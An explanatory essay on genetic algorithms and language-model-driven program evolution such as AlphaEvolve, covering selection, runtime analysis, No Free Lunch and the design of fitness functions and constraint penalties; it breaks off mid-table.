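# Genetic algorithms as autonomous optimisers: human goals, starting populations and intervention

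## What is a genetic algorithm, and what must a person supply?

A genetic algorithm searches for good solutions to a problem by imitating natural selection. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions and scores each one with a fitness function, a rule that a person has written. It produces more offspring from higher-scoring candidates, alters the offspring at random, and repeats the cycle for many generations. People use the method when they can measure how good a solution is but cannot calculate the best one directly, as with timetables, delivery routes or the shape of a fan blade. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, also lists modelling evolutionary systems as a use.

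One run of a genetic algorithm, from the starting population to the stopping rule, may take seconds or days, and nobody has to attend it. In that respect the algorithm is an autonomous optimiser. But somebody makes a number of decisions before the run begins, and these limit what the search can do.

### The loop, step by step

A person first chooses an encoding, the data format in which the program stores candidate solutions. In the knapsack problem, for example, a traveller has objects, each with a weight and a value, and wants the most valuable load that a bag can carry. A candidate can be stored as a string with one bit per object, where 1 means pack it and 0 means leave it behind. The encoding limits which solutions the program can find. This one can't represent packing two copies of the same object, so the program can never produce that solution.

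The format also determines which candidates lie close together. In ordinary binary, the numbers 7 and 8 are 0111 and 1000, so a search that flips bits has to flip all four to get from one to the other. In Gray code, another way of writing whole numbers in bits, they are 0100 and 1100, which differ by one bit.

Next the program fills the starting population, usually with random strings and often with hundreds or thousands of them. The user can also add solutions known or guessed to be good, which practitioners call seeding. The fitness function then scores each candidate. For the knapsack, it might return the total value of the packed objects, or 0 if they weigh too much. In engineering, a single score may require a simulation that runs for hours, in which case scoring takes up most of the run's computing time.

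Selection picks the parents of the next generation. Goldberg, in *A Simple Genetic Algorithm*, suggests a biased roulette wheel: each candidate gets a slot as wide as its share of the total fitness, and the program spins once for every parent it needs. In a population of p candidates, the candidate i with fitness f(i) therefore has the probability

Pr(i) = f(i) / (f(1) + f(2) + … + f(p))

on each spin. Weak candidates keep a chance of reproducing, though a small one.

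Crossover then builds new candidates from parts of two parents, in the simplest version by cutting both strings at the same place and swapping the ends. Mutation makes a small random change to a single candidate, such as flipping a bit. The offspring then replace some or all of the old candidates. Many programs also keep the best old candidate unchanged, a practice called elitism, so that the best score never falls. The program then returns to scoring unless it has met its stopping rule, which may be a target score, a fixed number of generations, an exhausted budget or a long stretch without improvement.

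A set of lecture slides, *Genetic Algorithms*, begins its pseudocode with the line GA(Fitness, Fitness-threshold, p, r, m). A person supplies all five arguments: the fitness function, the score at which to stop, the population size, the share of each generation that crossover produces, and the mutation rate. A person must also supply the encoding, which is not in the list because the pseudocode assumes it.

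### One generation by hand

OneMax is the standard test problem of the field. A candidate is a string of n bits and its fitness is the number of ones in it, so the best candidate is the string of all ones. The problem is useful because we already know the answer and can focus on what the loop does. Here is a population of four candidates with n = 8.

| Label | Candidate | Fitness | Chance of selection per spin |
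|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10110010 | 4 | 0.25 |
| B | 01101011 | 5 | 0.3125 |
| C | 00010100 | 2 | 0.125 |
| D | 11100110 | 5 | 0.3125 |

The four scores add up to 16, so on each spin A has a 4/16 chance of being picked, B and D have 5/16 each, and C has 2/16. Suppose two spins pick B and D, which happens about one time in five if the spins are independent. The program cuts both strings after bit 3, splitting B into 011|01011 and D into 111|00110. Swapping the ends gives 01100110, with fitness 4, and 11101011, with fitness 6.

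Crossover only redistributes the bits the parents already have. The parents have ten ones between them, and so do the children, though one child happened to get six. Both parents also have a 0 at bit 4, so no cut could have given a child a 1 there. Mutation can flip bit 4 of 11101011 to give 11111011, which has fitness 7. That would be a lucky flip, because six of the eight bits are already ones and flipping one bit at random would lower the score three times out of four.

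In the replacement step, the two children take the places of the two lowest scorers, A and C. The new population is B (5), D (5), 01100110 (4) and 11111011 (7). The average fitness has risen from 4 to 5.25 and the best from 5 to 7. However, A and C were the only candidates in the old population with a 1 at bit 4, and now only 11111011 has one. If the program did not protect its best candidate, it could lose that 1 in the next generation.

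The string 11111011 needs one more flip, at bit 6, to reach the goal of 11111111. If mutation flips each bit with probability 1/8, a common setting for strings of this length, this happens in about 5 of every 100 copies, because bit 6 has to change while the other seven stay the same. On longer strings, correcting the last few bits takes up a large part of the running time.

The example also shows how much a seemingly technical choice, the selection rule, can matter. Adding 100 to every score in the table leaves the ranking of the four candidates unchanged but puts all their chances of selection between 0.245 and 0.252. Selection by the wheel then barely favours the better candidates, and the search drifts. Tournament selection avoids this by drawing a few candidates at random and taking the best, so only the order of the scores matters. Whoever sets up the run has to choose between the two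 rules, and the goal doesn't determine which.

### Where the method came from

According to Reeves, in *Genetic Algorithms*, John Holland of the University of Michigan was the first to use the term "genetic algorithm", and his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* played a large part in creating the field. Alex Fraser in 1957 and Hans-Joachim Bremermann in 1958 had already published work on the same principles.

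Two related methods developed alongside genetic algorithms. Evolution strategies, which Ingo Rechenberg, Hans-Paul Schwefel and their co-workers developed in the 1960s and 1970s for engineering problems, work on lists of real numbers and adjust the size of their mutations during the run. Genetic programming applies the same loop to computer programs and scores each program by how well it does its task. The boundaries between these methods have since blurred. In a tutorial, Whitley describes genetic algorithms as a family of computational models that includes the canonical version and more experimental ones, and most people now use the term that loosely.

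### The same loop over programs

A random change to the text of a program usually breaks it, so recent systems for evolving software use a large language model to make the changes. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from its language model. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. One of its results is a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the recursive use of Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm.

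In each iteration, the software draws a parent program and a few other earlier programs from a database. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions. The language model returns a passage to find in the parent and the text to replace it with. The software applies this edit, runs the resulting child program through the evaluator (the usual name for the fitness function when candidates are programs) and stores the child with its scores.

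This is essentially the loop from the OneMax example. Drawing the parent is selection, and the edit is mutation. Some systems also use crossover, in which the model reads two or more parents and combines their ideas in a new program (Liang, He and colleagues, *EvoMaestro*, 2026). Replacement is looser than in the classical version, since the database keeps many old programs. AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source program with the same design, keep several separate populations, or islands, and occasionally let top scorers migrate between them. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the islands guard against premature convergence, in which the members of a population become nearly identical before a good solution appears.

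The main difference is in the mutations. A bit flip is made without regard to whether it will help, whereas a language model can propose an edit for a reason. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, one edit to an image classifier adds layers to the network and swaps the training method for a variant that guards against overfitting, with a short explanation of why both should help. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, argue that this can justify the high cost of calling a language model, because the search may need thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates than ordinary local search. They acknowledge that brute force is hard to beat when a score is quick to compute. To address this, they evolve programs that themselves run a search. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best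 object it finds.

### What the user of such a system hands over

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) list three things that an AlphaEvolve user supplies: a problem statement in ordinary language, an initial program, and an evaluator. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) name two core inputs, the program and the evaluator, but they also ask for a problem definition and background knowledge at the start.

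A classical genetic algorithm has no counterpart to the problem statement. A bit flip cannot follow instructions, so the goal reaches the search almost entirely through the scores. A language model reads the problem statement each time it writes an edit, so the goal also influences which changes are proposed. Novikov and colleagues used both the prompt and the scores in their work on matrix multiplication. They wanted exact solutions in whole or half numbers, so the prompt asked for programs that produce nearly whole numbers, and the evaluator rounded every entry before checking it. If the prompt and the evaluator conflict, the evaluator determines which changes survive, because it alone produces the scores.

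Novikov and colleagues require the initial program to be complete, but its functions can be single lines that return a constant. The user puts markers around the blocks that the language model may rewrite, and everything outside them stays fixed. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* sets a stricter requirement for the commercial service. The code should already work correctly, and a plain-language description is not a substitute.

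A person's main responsibility is the evaluator, which scores candidate solutions. Google supplies the language models, the database and the component that writes the prompts, but the customer must design the evaluator, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. If solutions can't be scored automatically, Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* advises building a simulation or a stand-in measure before using the system. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes the same pipeline, asks for an "unhackable" evaluator that people design by hand. Turning a human goal into such a score is difficult even for experts.

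A person must also choose an encoding before seeing any results, a step that is easy to overlook when every candidate is a program. They can give AlphaEvolve the same mathematical problem as a raw string to improve, a function that constructs the solution from scratch, or a search procedure that looks for the solution within a time limit. Novikov and colleagues hypothesise that constructing the solution works better when it is highly symmetric, and that search procedures work better otherwise.

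Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a complete example in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*. Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but it is very slow. The engineers wrote prompts describing the algorithm and the chip, and chose well-optimised existing code as the initial program. They let the search edit enough of that code to leave room for improvement, but not so much that an edit could weaken the security guarantees. Their evaluator rejected any candidate that failed its correctness or security checks and scored the rest by their speed on the actual chips. The search ran for up to 24 hours on 100 chips and cut the time of one central operation from 10 to 4 milliseconds. A programmer then reviewed the best program before merging it into the library. The engineers would like to automate this review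 too, but they write that proving the new code does the same as the old is an unsolved research problem.

### What "autonomous" means here

A genetic algorithm is autonomous in the sense that its loop runs without a person. Once it has a way to score candidates, it can generate, score and discard thousands of them until it meets a stopping rule. Liang and colleagues report that in all existing systems of the AlphaEvolve type, the loop is fully automatic until it reaches a time budget, a target score or a maximum number of programs. Bäuerle and colleagues distinguish this inner loop from an outer one, in which an expert sets the objective, reads the results and adjusts the set-up for the next run.

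The loop does not choose its own goal. It has no step for judging whether more ones in a string, or fewer milliseconds on a chip, are worth having. Novikov and colleagues show this division in their diagram of AlphaEvolve, where a human defines "What?" and the system works out "How?".

The slogan oversimplifies a little, because the people who mark the blocks and choose the encoding also decide a fair amount of the "how", and language models have begun to help with the "what". In the interface that Bäuerle and colleagues built, an assistant drafts the problem statement, the initial program and the evaluator from a short description, and the user corrects them. In internal tests, neither the descriptions nor the drafts were always right the first time. AlphaEvolve can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as a program's simplicity, and use the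 grade as an additional score, but a person has to request this grade and can remove it.

The table sets out the main decisions and who usually makes them.

| Decision | In a classical genetic algorithm | In language-model-driven evolution | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Bit string, list of numbers or tree | Program that constructs a solution or searches for one; blocks open to change | A person, before the run |
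| Fitness | Formula or simulation | Evaluator that runs each program and returns scores | A person; a language model may draft the evaluator |
| Starting population | Random candidates, sometimes with seeds | One initial program, or a few | A random generator in the classical case, a person where there are seeds or an initial program |
| Operators | Rules for selection, crossover and mutation | Choice of language models and design of the prompt | A person or the software's default settings; the program carries out each change |
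| Parameters | Population size, crossover and mutation rates | Number of islands, time limit for each evaluation | A person or the default settings; some algorithms adjust their own mutation rate |
| Stopping | Target score, number of generations or lack of progress | Time budget, target score or maximum number of programs | A person sets the rule and the program applies it |
| Acceptance of the result | Inspection, or a trial outside the simulation | Code review, further tests or a proof | A person |

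## How does selection with random change find good solutions?

Selection and random change can each do little alone, because selection creates nothing new and most mutations make a candidate worse. Together they can find a good solution surprisingly fast on some problems, but are too slow to be practical on others. Researchers usually measure the time in fitness evaluations, since scoring candidates is typically the slowest step.

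### How fast selection copies the best candidate

In *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, Goldberg and Deb studied selection without crossover or mutation. They calculated the takeover time, which is the number of generations until copies of the best candidate fill all but one place in the population.

For tournaments of two, the calculation is short. Suppose that one candidate in a population of 100 is better than all the others. A tournament picks one of the others only if both entrants are others, which has probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. The best candidate's expected share therefore rises from 1% to about 2%. The same squaring happens in every generation, so after t generations the others hold a share of 0.99^(2^t). The best candidate has about 15% of the places after four generations, 47% after six, 92% after eight and 99.4% after nine. For a population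 of M candidates and tournaments of size s, Goldberg and Deb give the approximation

t* = (ln M + ln ln M) / ln s

which comes to 8.8 generations for M = 100 and s = 2. Doubling the population adds only about one generation, and tournaments of four halve the time. The roulette wheel is much slower. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, takeover needs roughly M ln M generations, or about 460 for a population of 100, because the best candidate's advantage shrinks as the average catches up with it.

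These figures are averages, and a single copy of the best candidate can still disappear by chance. If the draws are independent and the program doesn't automatically keep its best candidate, the probability that 100 tournaments of two never draw it is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

A short takeover time isn't necessarily good. It guarantees only many copies of the best candidate so far, which may be a poor one, and fast copying encourages premature convergence. Goldberg and Deb suggest using takeover time as a rough guide to when mutation becomes the main source of new candidates.

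### How mutation and selection solve OneMax

The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm (EA) is the simplest algorithm that combines the two processes. It has one parent and no crossover. In each step it copies the parent, flips each of the copy's n bits with probability 1/n, and keeps this child if its score is at least as high as the parent's. We can work out how long the algorithm takes to find the best solution on OneMax, where the score is the number of ones.

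Suppose the parent has i ones, and so n − i zeros. One way to improve is to flip one particular zero and leave every other bit alone. This has probability (1/n)(1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. There are n − i zeros to choose from, so the chance of an improvement is at least (n − i)/(en), and the expected wait for one is at most en/(n − i) evaluations. In the worst case the search starts with no ones and has to pass through every score from 0 to n − 1. Adding up the waits gives

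en/n + en/(n − 1) + … + en/1 = en(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)

The sum in brackets is close to ln n, so the total is about e·n·ln n. For n = 100 that is roughly 1,250 evaluations. Guessing whole strings at random would take about 10^30 on average, because there are 2^100 possible strings. The (1+1) EA needs far fewer because it keeps each gain, so it doesn't have to get all the bits right at once.

The last zero takes about 270 of these evaluations, and the last ten take about 800. A random starting string has about half its bits right, but this saves little. In *Fixed-Target Runtime Analysis*, Buzdalov, Doerr and colleagues (2021) prove an upper bound for random starts. For n = 100, the bound is about 1,220 evaluations, compared with about 1,400 from a string of zeros.

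The same argument works on other problems. We divide the candidates into fitness levels, find a lower limit on the chance of moving from each level to a higher one, and add up the expected waits. But a candidate's score can be a poor measure of its distance from the optimum. For example, if the first bit is worth n − 1 points and every other bit is worth one, then 1000…0 and 0111…1 have the same score, although the first is n − 1 flips from the optimum and the second is one flip away.

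In *Drift Analysis*, Lengler (2018) explains the method that researchers now use in such cases. They choose a measure of distance from the goal, which need not be the fitness, and calculate how much it falls in an average step. If it falls by at least δ on average wherever the search is, the expected time to reach the goal is at most the starting distance divided by δ. Researchers have used more refined versions of this argument to show that the (1+1) EA needs on the order of n log n evaluations on every linear function, where each bit adds its own fixed amount to the score. The original proof took seven pages, and a later one takes one page.

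### What crossover can add

The (1+1) EA solves OneMax without crossover. The (1+(λ,λ)) GA solves it faster with crossover, which it uses in an unusual way, to repair a damaged child. Antipov, Buzdalov and Doerr (2020) describe the algorithm in *First Steps Towards a Runtime Analysis When Starting With a Good Solution*. It keeps one current string x, and each iteration has two phases.

1. In the mutation phase, the algorithm draws a number ℓ, which is λ on average. It makes λ copies of x, flips ℓ random bits in each, and keeps the best copy, x′.
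2. In the crossover phase, it makes λ children. Each child takes each bit from x′ with probability 1/λ and from x otherwise. The best child replaces x unless it is worse.

Suppose a string of 100 bits has one zero left, λ is set to 10, and ℓ also comes out as 10. Each of the ten copies then has a 1 in 10 chance of flipping the remaining zero, so the chance that at least one does is about 65%. A copy that flips it also turns nine ones into zeros, so it has 91 ones, compared with its parent's 99. The (1+1) EA would discard this copy, but here it wins the mutation phase because the copies that missed the zero have only 89 ones.

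Crossover then has to keep the one good change and drop the nine bad ones. A single child has a 0.1 × 0.9^9 chance of doing this, or about 4%, and the chance that at least one of ten children does is 33%. The whole iteration uses 20 evaluations and succeeds about 21% of the time. With the same 20 evaluations, the (1+1) EA would find the last bit about 7% of the time, and a search that always flips exactly one bit would find it about 18% of the time.

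The best value of λ changes during the run, since a string with many zeros is easy to improve and needs fewer copies. The algorithm can adjust λ itself with the one-fifth rule, which multiplies λ by a constant A after an iteration without improvement and divides it by A^4 after a success. This keeps λ steady when one iteration in five succeeds. Antipov and colleagues report that with this rule the expected time on OneMax is linear in n, whereas the best fixed λ gives roughly n√(log n).

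This shows that crossover can help, but OneMax is unusually easy because each bit can be improved independently. On MAX-3SAT, where the goal is to satisfy as many logical conditions as possible, the score is a less reliable guide to the distance from the optimum, and the self-adjusting version performed poorly until researchers capped λ. Even on OneMax the algorithm could be improved, since the best possible method that learns only from scores needs on the order of n/log n evaluations.

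### Schemas and building blocks

The older explanation of crossover comes from John Holland, and it is about pieces of strings. A schema is a template such as \*11\*\*\*\*\*, where the asterisks stand for either bit. Every string with ones at positions 2 and 3 is an instance of this one. Holland's schema theorem of 1975 gives a lower limit on the expected number of instances in the next generation when selection is proportional to fitness:

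E[m(H, t+1)] ≥ m(H, t) · (f(H) / f̄) · (1 − ε)

Here m(H, t) is the number of instances of schema H in generation t, f(H) is their average fitness, f̄ is the average fitness of the whole population, and ε is an upper limit on the chance that crossover or mutation destroys an instance. Crossover cuts strings at random places, so it is less likely to break up a schema whose fixed bits lie close together, and mutation is less likely to damage one with few fixed bits. So short schemas of above-average fitness tend to spread.

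The four-string OneMax population from the previous section had an average fitness of 4. Strings B and D are instances of \*11\*\*\*\*\* and both have fitness 5, so selection by the wheel raises the expected number of instances from 2 to 2.5. Strings A and C are instances of \*\*\*1\*\*\*\* and have an average fitness of 3, so the expected number of instances of that schema falls from 2 to 1.5. The optimum needs a 1 at that position, but the schema declines because the strings that carry it happen to have few 1s elsewhere.

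The first problem with using the theorem to explain why genetic algorithms succeed is that f(H) depends on which strings are in the population. The population changes every generation, so one can't apply the same growth rate repeatedly. Another problem is that crossover appears in the formula only as a possible loss, inside ε, so the theorem gives no reason to include it.

Holland's building-block hypothesis is meant to explain why genetic algorithms find good solutions. It holds that a genetic algorithm works well when short, high-fitness schemas can combine into larger schemas of even higher fitness. Unlike the schema theorem, the hypothesis could be false for a given problem.

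Holland also compared selection to a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts, who must divide the coins between trying all the machines and playing the one that looks best. John Grefenstette and James Baker objected that a genetic algorithm doesn't divide its trials this way on a partly deceptive function, where the averages for single bits point away from the best combination. Goldberg and Deb replied that the algorithm can treat three interacting bits as one machine with eight arms, one for each combination, as long as the bits are close enough together for crossover to keep them intact. I think this condition is a large concession, because whoever chooses the encoding decides where the bits go, usually without knowing which of them interact.

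### The Royal Road experiments

Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland designed a set of test problems, the Royal Road functions, that should have suited a genetic algorithm well if the building-block hypothesis were right. In the simplest, R1, a candidate has 64 bits divided into eight blocks of eight. Each block of all ones adds 8 points and an incomplete block adds nothing, so the best score is 64. Crossover should be able to combine completed blocks from different parents.

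Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, compared a genetic algorithm with three hill climbers over 200 runs. Two of the hill climbers never found the optimum within 256,000 evaluations. The third, random-mutation hill climbing, flips one randomly chosen bit at a time and keeps the change unless the score falls. It needed 6,179 evaluations on average, while the genetic algorithm needed 61,334.

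The main cause they identify is hitchhiking. When a string completes a new block, its high score lets it spread quickly through the population, and any zeros elsewhere in the string spread with it. This takeover removes the variety the population needs to complete the remaining blocks.

Mitchell and colleagues also calculated how well the genetic algorithm could have done without this problem. Their idealised version draws a fresh random string at every evaluation and immediately copies any newly completed block into a saved string. It would need about 700 evaluations on R1, compared with a predicted 6,549 for the hill climber. It needs fewer because it tests all eight blocks at once, whereas the hill climber changes one bit at a time and wastes many flips on blocks that are already complete. The idealised version isn't usable because the blocks must be known in advance, but it gives real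 algorithms a target.

To get closer to it, they designed R4, which has 128 bits in 16 blocks and gives extra rewards for completing neighbouring blocks together. The rewards increase slowly, so a good string is less likely to take over the population. With a population of 500, the genetic algorithm reached the second and third of four levels much faster than the hill climber, and the third about twice as often. Neither reached the top level within a million evaluations.

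R1 is strong evidence against assuming that crossover will exploit building blocks wherever they exist. R4 is weaker evidence in the other direction, because the researchers had redesigned the problem to reduce hitchhiking and called the results preliminary. Hill climbers also succeeded on problems that were not toy problems. Juels and Wattenberg found that simple random hill climbing did at least as well as specially designed genetic algorithms on two problems from the genetic-algorithm literature, one of which was scheduling jobs on machines.

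### When no small change helps

The hill climber that won on R1 can't leave a local optimum if doing so requires flipping two or more bits at once. Jump functions isolate this difficulty. Their score rises with the number of ones, as in OneMax, until only k zeros are left. Strings with fewer than k zeros score badly, except for the string of all ones, which has the highest score.

A search that flips one bit at a time gets stuck forever at the edge of this gap if k is at least 2. The (1+1) EA can cross it, but only by flipping exactly the k remaining zeros in one step. This has probability (1/n)^k · (1 − 1/n)^(n−k), so the expected wait is between n^k and e·n^k evaluations. For n = 100, it is about 27,000 evaluations when k = 2, 2.7 million when k = 3 and 260 million when k = 4. If each evaluation is a one-hour simulation, crossing even a two-bit gap takes about three years on one machine.

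A higher mutation rate helps somewhat. The best rate for crossing the gap is k/n, which for k = 3 reduces the wait from 2.7 million evaluations to about 0.7 million. But the user has to know the width of the gap beforehand to set this rate. A user who doesn't know it can draw the rate at random for each mutation, usually low but occasionally high. Antipov and colleagues cite a proof that this performs almost as well on Jump functions as the best rate for each gap. The search still gets much slower as the gap widens, because the scores inside the gap don't indicate that the optimum lies beyond it.

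### The No Free Lunch theorem

The results so far depend heavily on the problem, and it is natural to ask whether some algorithm is best overall. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that in one precise sense there isn't one. Take a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, and let F be the set of all functions that assign a score to every candidate. For any two search algorithms a and b, any number m of evaluations and any sequence d of m scores,

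Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where both sums run over every f in F, and P is the probability that the algorithm sees the scores d in that order. Evaluations of the same candidate count only once. Any measure of performance that depends only on the observed scores therefore has the same average for both algorithms.

A small case shows why. Sixteen possible functions assign a score of 0 or 1 to each of the four two-bit strings. Whichever string an algorithm tries first, eight of the functions give it a 1. Whatever the result, half of the remaining possible functions give a 1 to the next string, and the same is true for each later string. Past scores contain no information about untested strings, so no rule for choosing the next string can help. Averaged over all functions, a genetic algorithm does no better than random search, and an algorithm that moves towards higher scores is no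 better at finding a high score than one that moves towards lower scores.

The usual reply is that nobody needs to optimise every possible function. Most of them have scores with no pattern, whereas in real problems similar candidates often have similar scores. A later version of the theorem makes this reply more precise. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all algorithms perform equally on a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that for any function in the set, every function obtained by shuffling its scores among the candidates is also in the set.

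OneMax shows how demanding this condition is. On two-bit strings its scores are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and there are 12 ways to assign them to the four strings. Only four of the resulting functions count the bits that match some target string. In the other eight, the worst string is one flip away from the best, so the score does not indicate how far a string is from the best one. The theorem does not apply to the four matching functions alone, and some algorithms can be better than others on them.

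Igel and Toussaint add that sets closed under permutation are a negligible fraction of all possible sets. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, rightly objects that this proves little, since real problems aren't a random choice from all possible sets either. He is more convinced by results showing that specific kinds of problem, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, are not closed under permutation.

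But even if the theorem doesn't apply, that doesn't show that a genetic algorithm is a good choice. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) emphasises that an uneven distribution of real problems doesn't by itself show which algorithm to use. McDermott suggests that the common general-purpose algorithms may already suit the kinds of problem people care about. This is plausible and fits their record in practice, but it is an assumption about the problems. To choose a genetic algorithm, the user needs some reason to expect that small changes to a candidate usually cause small changes in its score, or that good parts of different candidates work well together. Both depend on the encoding as well as the problem.

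### Language-model-driven evolution against independent sampling

The simplest alternative to a system like AlphaEvolve is to ask the language model for many separate programs and keep the best. Each request contains only the task description, so no attempt builds on an earlier one. If this works as well as evolution, the good results come mainly from the language model and the evaluator, and selection adds little.

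In October 2026, Oved, Pony and colleagues tested this in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They used three evolutionary systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks (two geometry problems and three computer systems problems). They ran each of the 15 combinations of system and task 40 times with gpt-5-mini, for 200 iterations per run, and compared the results with 8,000 independent attempts per task.

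Earlier comparisons usually gave evolutionary search and independent sampling the same number of programs. Oved and colleagues instead gave them the same number of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. An evolutionary step used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because the prompt contains the parent program and part of the archive. An independent attempt used 4,000 to 6,000. Independent sampling therefore gets about six times as many attempts for the same number of tokens.

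The table gives the best score from evolution divided by the best score from sampling at equal token budgets. Each range covers the three evolutionary systems, and the last column comes from smaller follow-up experiments with other models.

| Task | gpt-5-mini | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (spread points in a triangle so that no three form a very small triangle) | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
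| Packing circles in a square | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Planning data broadcasts (Cloudcast) | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (gemini-2.5-flash) |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (gemini-2.5-flash) |
| Serving language models (PRISM) | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (gemini-2.5-flash) |

With gpt-5-mini, evolution beat sampling by more than 5% only on the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues suggest that this task allows a long series of improvements, so editing a good program keeps helping, while on the other four tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good. The model also matters, since on Cloudcast evolution was roughly level with sampling when using gpt-5-mini but more than 50% ahead when using gemini-2.5-flash.

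According to the abstract, unfair accounting explains most of evolution's usual advantage, but the detailed results support a smaller role for it. After the researchers removed invalid programs, evolution's average advantage with gpt-5-mini was only 9% at equal numbers of programs and 7% at equal numbers of tokens. The largest single correction came from checking the programs for validity. On transaction scheduling, one system appeared to beat sampling by a factor of five, but its best program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. After the check, the system's advantage was 2%.

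The study may also underestimate evolution. The comparison stops at 28 to 48 million tokens, depending on the task, because the researchers had no more independent samples. This covers only about a fifth of the evolutionary data, and evolution was still improving at that point while sampling had nearly levelled off. Percentages can also understate the value of a result. AlphaEvolve saved only one multiplication out of 49, or 2%, but that saving was the purpose of the search.

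Evolution may also work without many of its usual components. Oved and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Jacob Beck, Philip Ogren and Ari Kobren, who argue that one can drop the archive and repeatedly sample edits to the best verified program, which is essentially hill climbing with a language model. They also cite Akshat Gupta and colleagues, who varied the components of such systems at equal budgets and found that no configuration was best on every task.

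## How does a human goal become a score that the search can follow?

On OneMax the score and the goal are the same, but most people start with a goal in words, such as a timetable that works or a robot that can walk, and have to write a function that turns that goal into a score. The function has to rank finished solutions as its author would. It also has to reward partial progress, because selection can't favour a promising candidate that scores no higher than the rest.

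A fitness function can give the best solution the highest score and still guide the search poorly. The 64-bit Royal Road function R1 rewards only complete blocks of 1s, and random-mutation hill climbing needed about 6,200 evaluations to solve it. The same algorithm would need only about 260 if each individual 1 earned a point, and about 2 × 10^19 if the perfect string scored 1 and all others 0. All three functions give the same string the highest score and differ only in how they score the others.

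It is just as easy to write a score that the search can follow but that ranks an unusable result above a usable one. Suppose a school gives a timetable one point for each lesson at the teacher's preferred time and subtracts one point for each clash. This score rises in small steps, so the search can follow it. But a timetable with 400 preferred times and one clash, which the school can't use, scores 399, while a usable timetable with 390 preferred times and no clashes scores 390.

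Adding a reward for intermediate steps can help with the second demand while making the first harder to meet. In a factory, an order may be late because its last step is waiting for an earlier one. The earlier step has to be done sooner, but moving it doesn't change the completion time at first, so a score based only on the deadline doesn't improve. The planner can add a small penalty for delay at every step. If this penalty is too heavy, the search will select schedules in which many steps are early but the order is late.

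### Partial scores for an unfinished solution

Bäuerle and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which a mathematician and a member of the AlphaEvolve team try to repair a score of this kind. The mathematician wanted to slice all the edges in a problem with as few hyperplanes as possible, and the score was the number of hyperplanes. A hyperplane is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, like a line in a plane or a plane in ordinary space. The search easily got down to n hyperplanes, or n − 1 with a hint from the mathematician. After that it kept trying new ideas with no sign of whether they were getting closer to a lower number. The team member attributed this to the reward being too sparse.

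The mathematician asked about partial scores, where 5.1 would mean six hyperplanes that were close to being five. The team member suggested that five hyperplanes covering almost everything might deserve a better score than six covering a sixth each. The mathematician thought the share of edges sliced was a natural measure, but warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". The team member then proposed a fairly high penalty for missed edges, so that complete solutions would still rank first but the search could pass through incomplete ones.

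In an ordinary cube, for example, three planes, each halfway between two opposite faces, slice all 12 edges. Two planes can slice at most 10. A two-plane candidate can therefore look 83% complete even though no two planes slice every edge. If the search minimises the number of planes plus a penalty p for each missed edge, the complete solution scores 3 and the best pair scores 2 + 2p. With p = 0.4, the pair scores better, at 2.8. The complete solution scores better only if p is greater than 0.5.

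The conversation ends with a plan, so it doesn't show that the penalty helped. It does suggest keeping a separate record of the best score among candidates with no violations, a useful safeguard that some participants in the study also wanted. The penalised score can then guide the search, while people judge the result by the score in that record.

### Limits that a solution must respect

Missed edges are one example of a broken constraint. Deb writes in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms* that penalties have been the most popular way to handle constraints because they are simple and easy to implement. However, it is difficult to decide how large the penalties should be.

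Suppose a knapsack has a capacity of 10. Candidate A has value 20 and weight 10, and candidate B has value 26 and weight 13. With a penalty of r per unit of excess weight, A scores 20 and B scores 26 − 3r. B is too heavy for the knapsack, but it still outscores A if r is below 2. Other overweight loads may require a larger penalty. For example, a load with value 31 and weight 11 outscores A if r is below 11.

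Setting r very high can hurt the search, because an overweight load may lie on the way to a better legal one. Suppose A and B come from three objects: P (weight 7, value 16), Q (weight 3, value 4) and R (weight 3, value 6). A contains P and Q, and B contains all three. The best legal load, C, contains P and R and has value 22. A hill climber that changes one object at a time can only get from A to C by first dropping Q, which lowers the score to 16, or by first adding R, which gives the overweight load B.

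| Penalty r | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Where a hill climber starting from A ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 23 | 22 | B, which is overweight |
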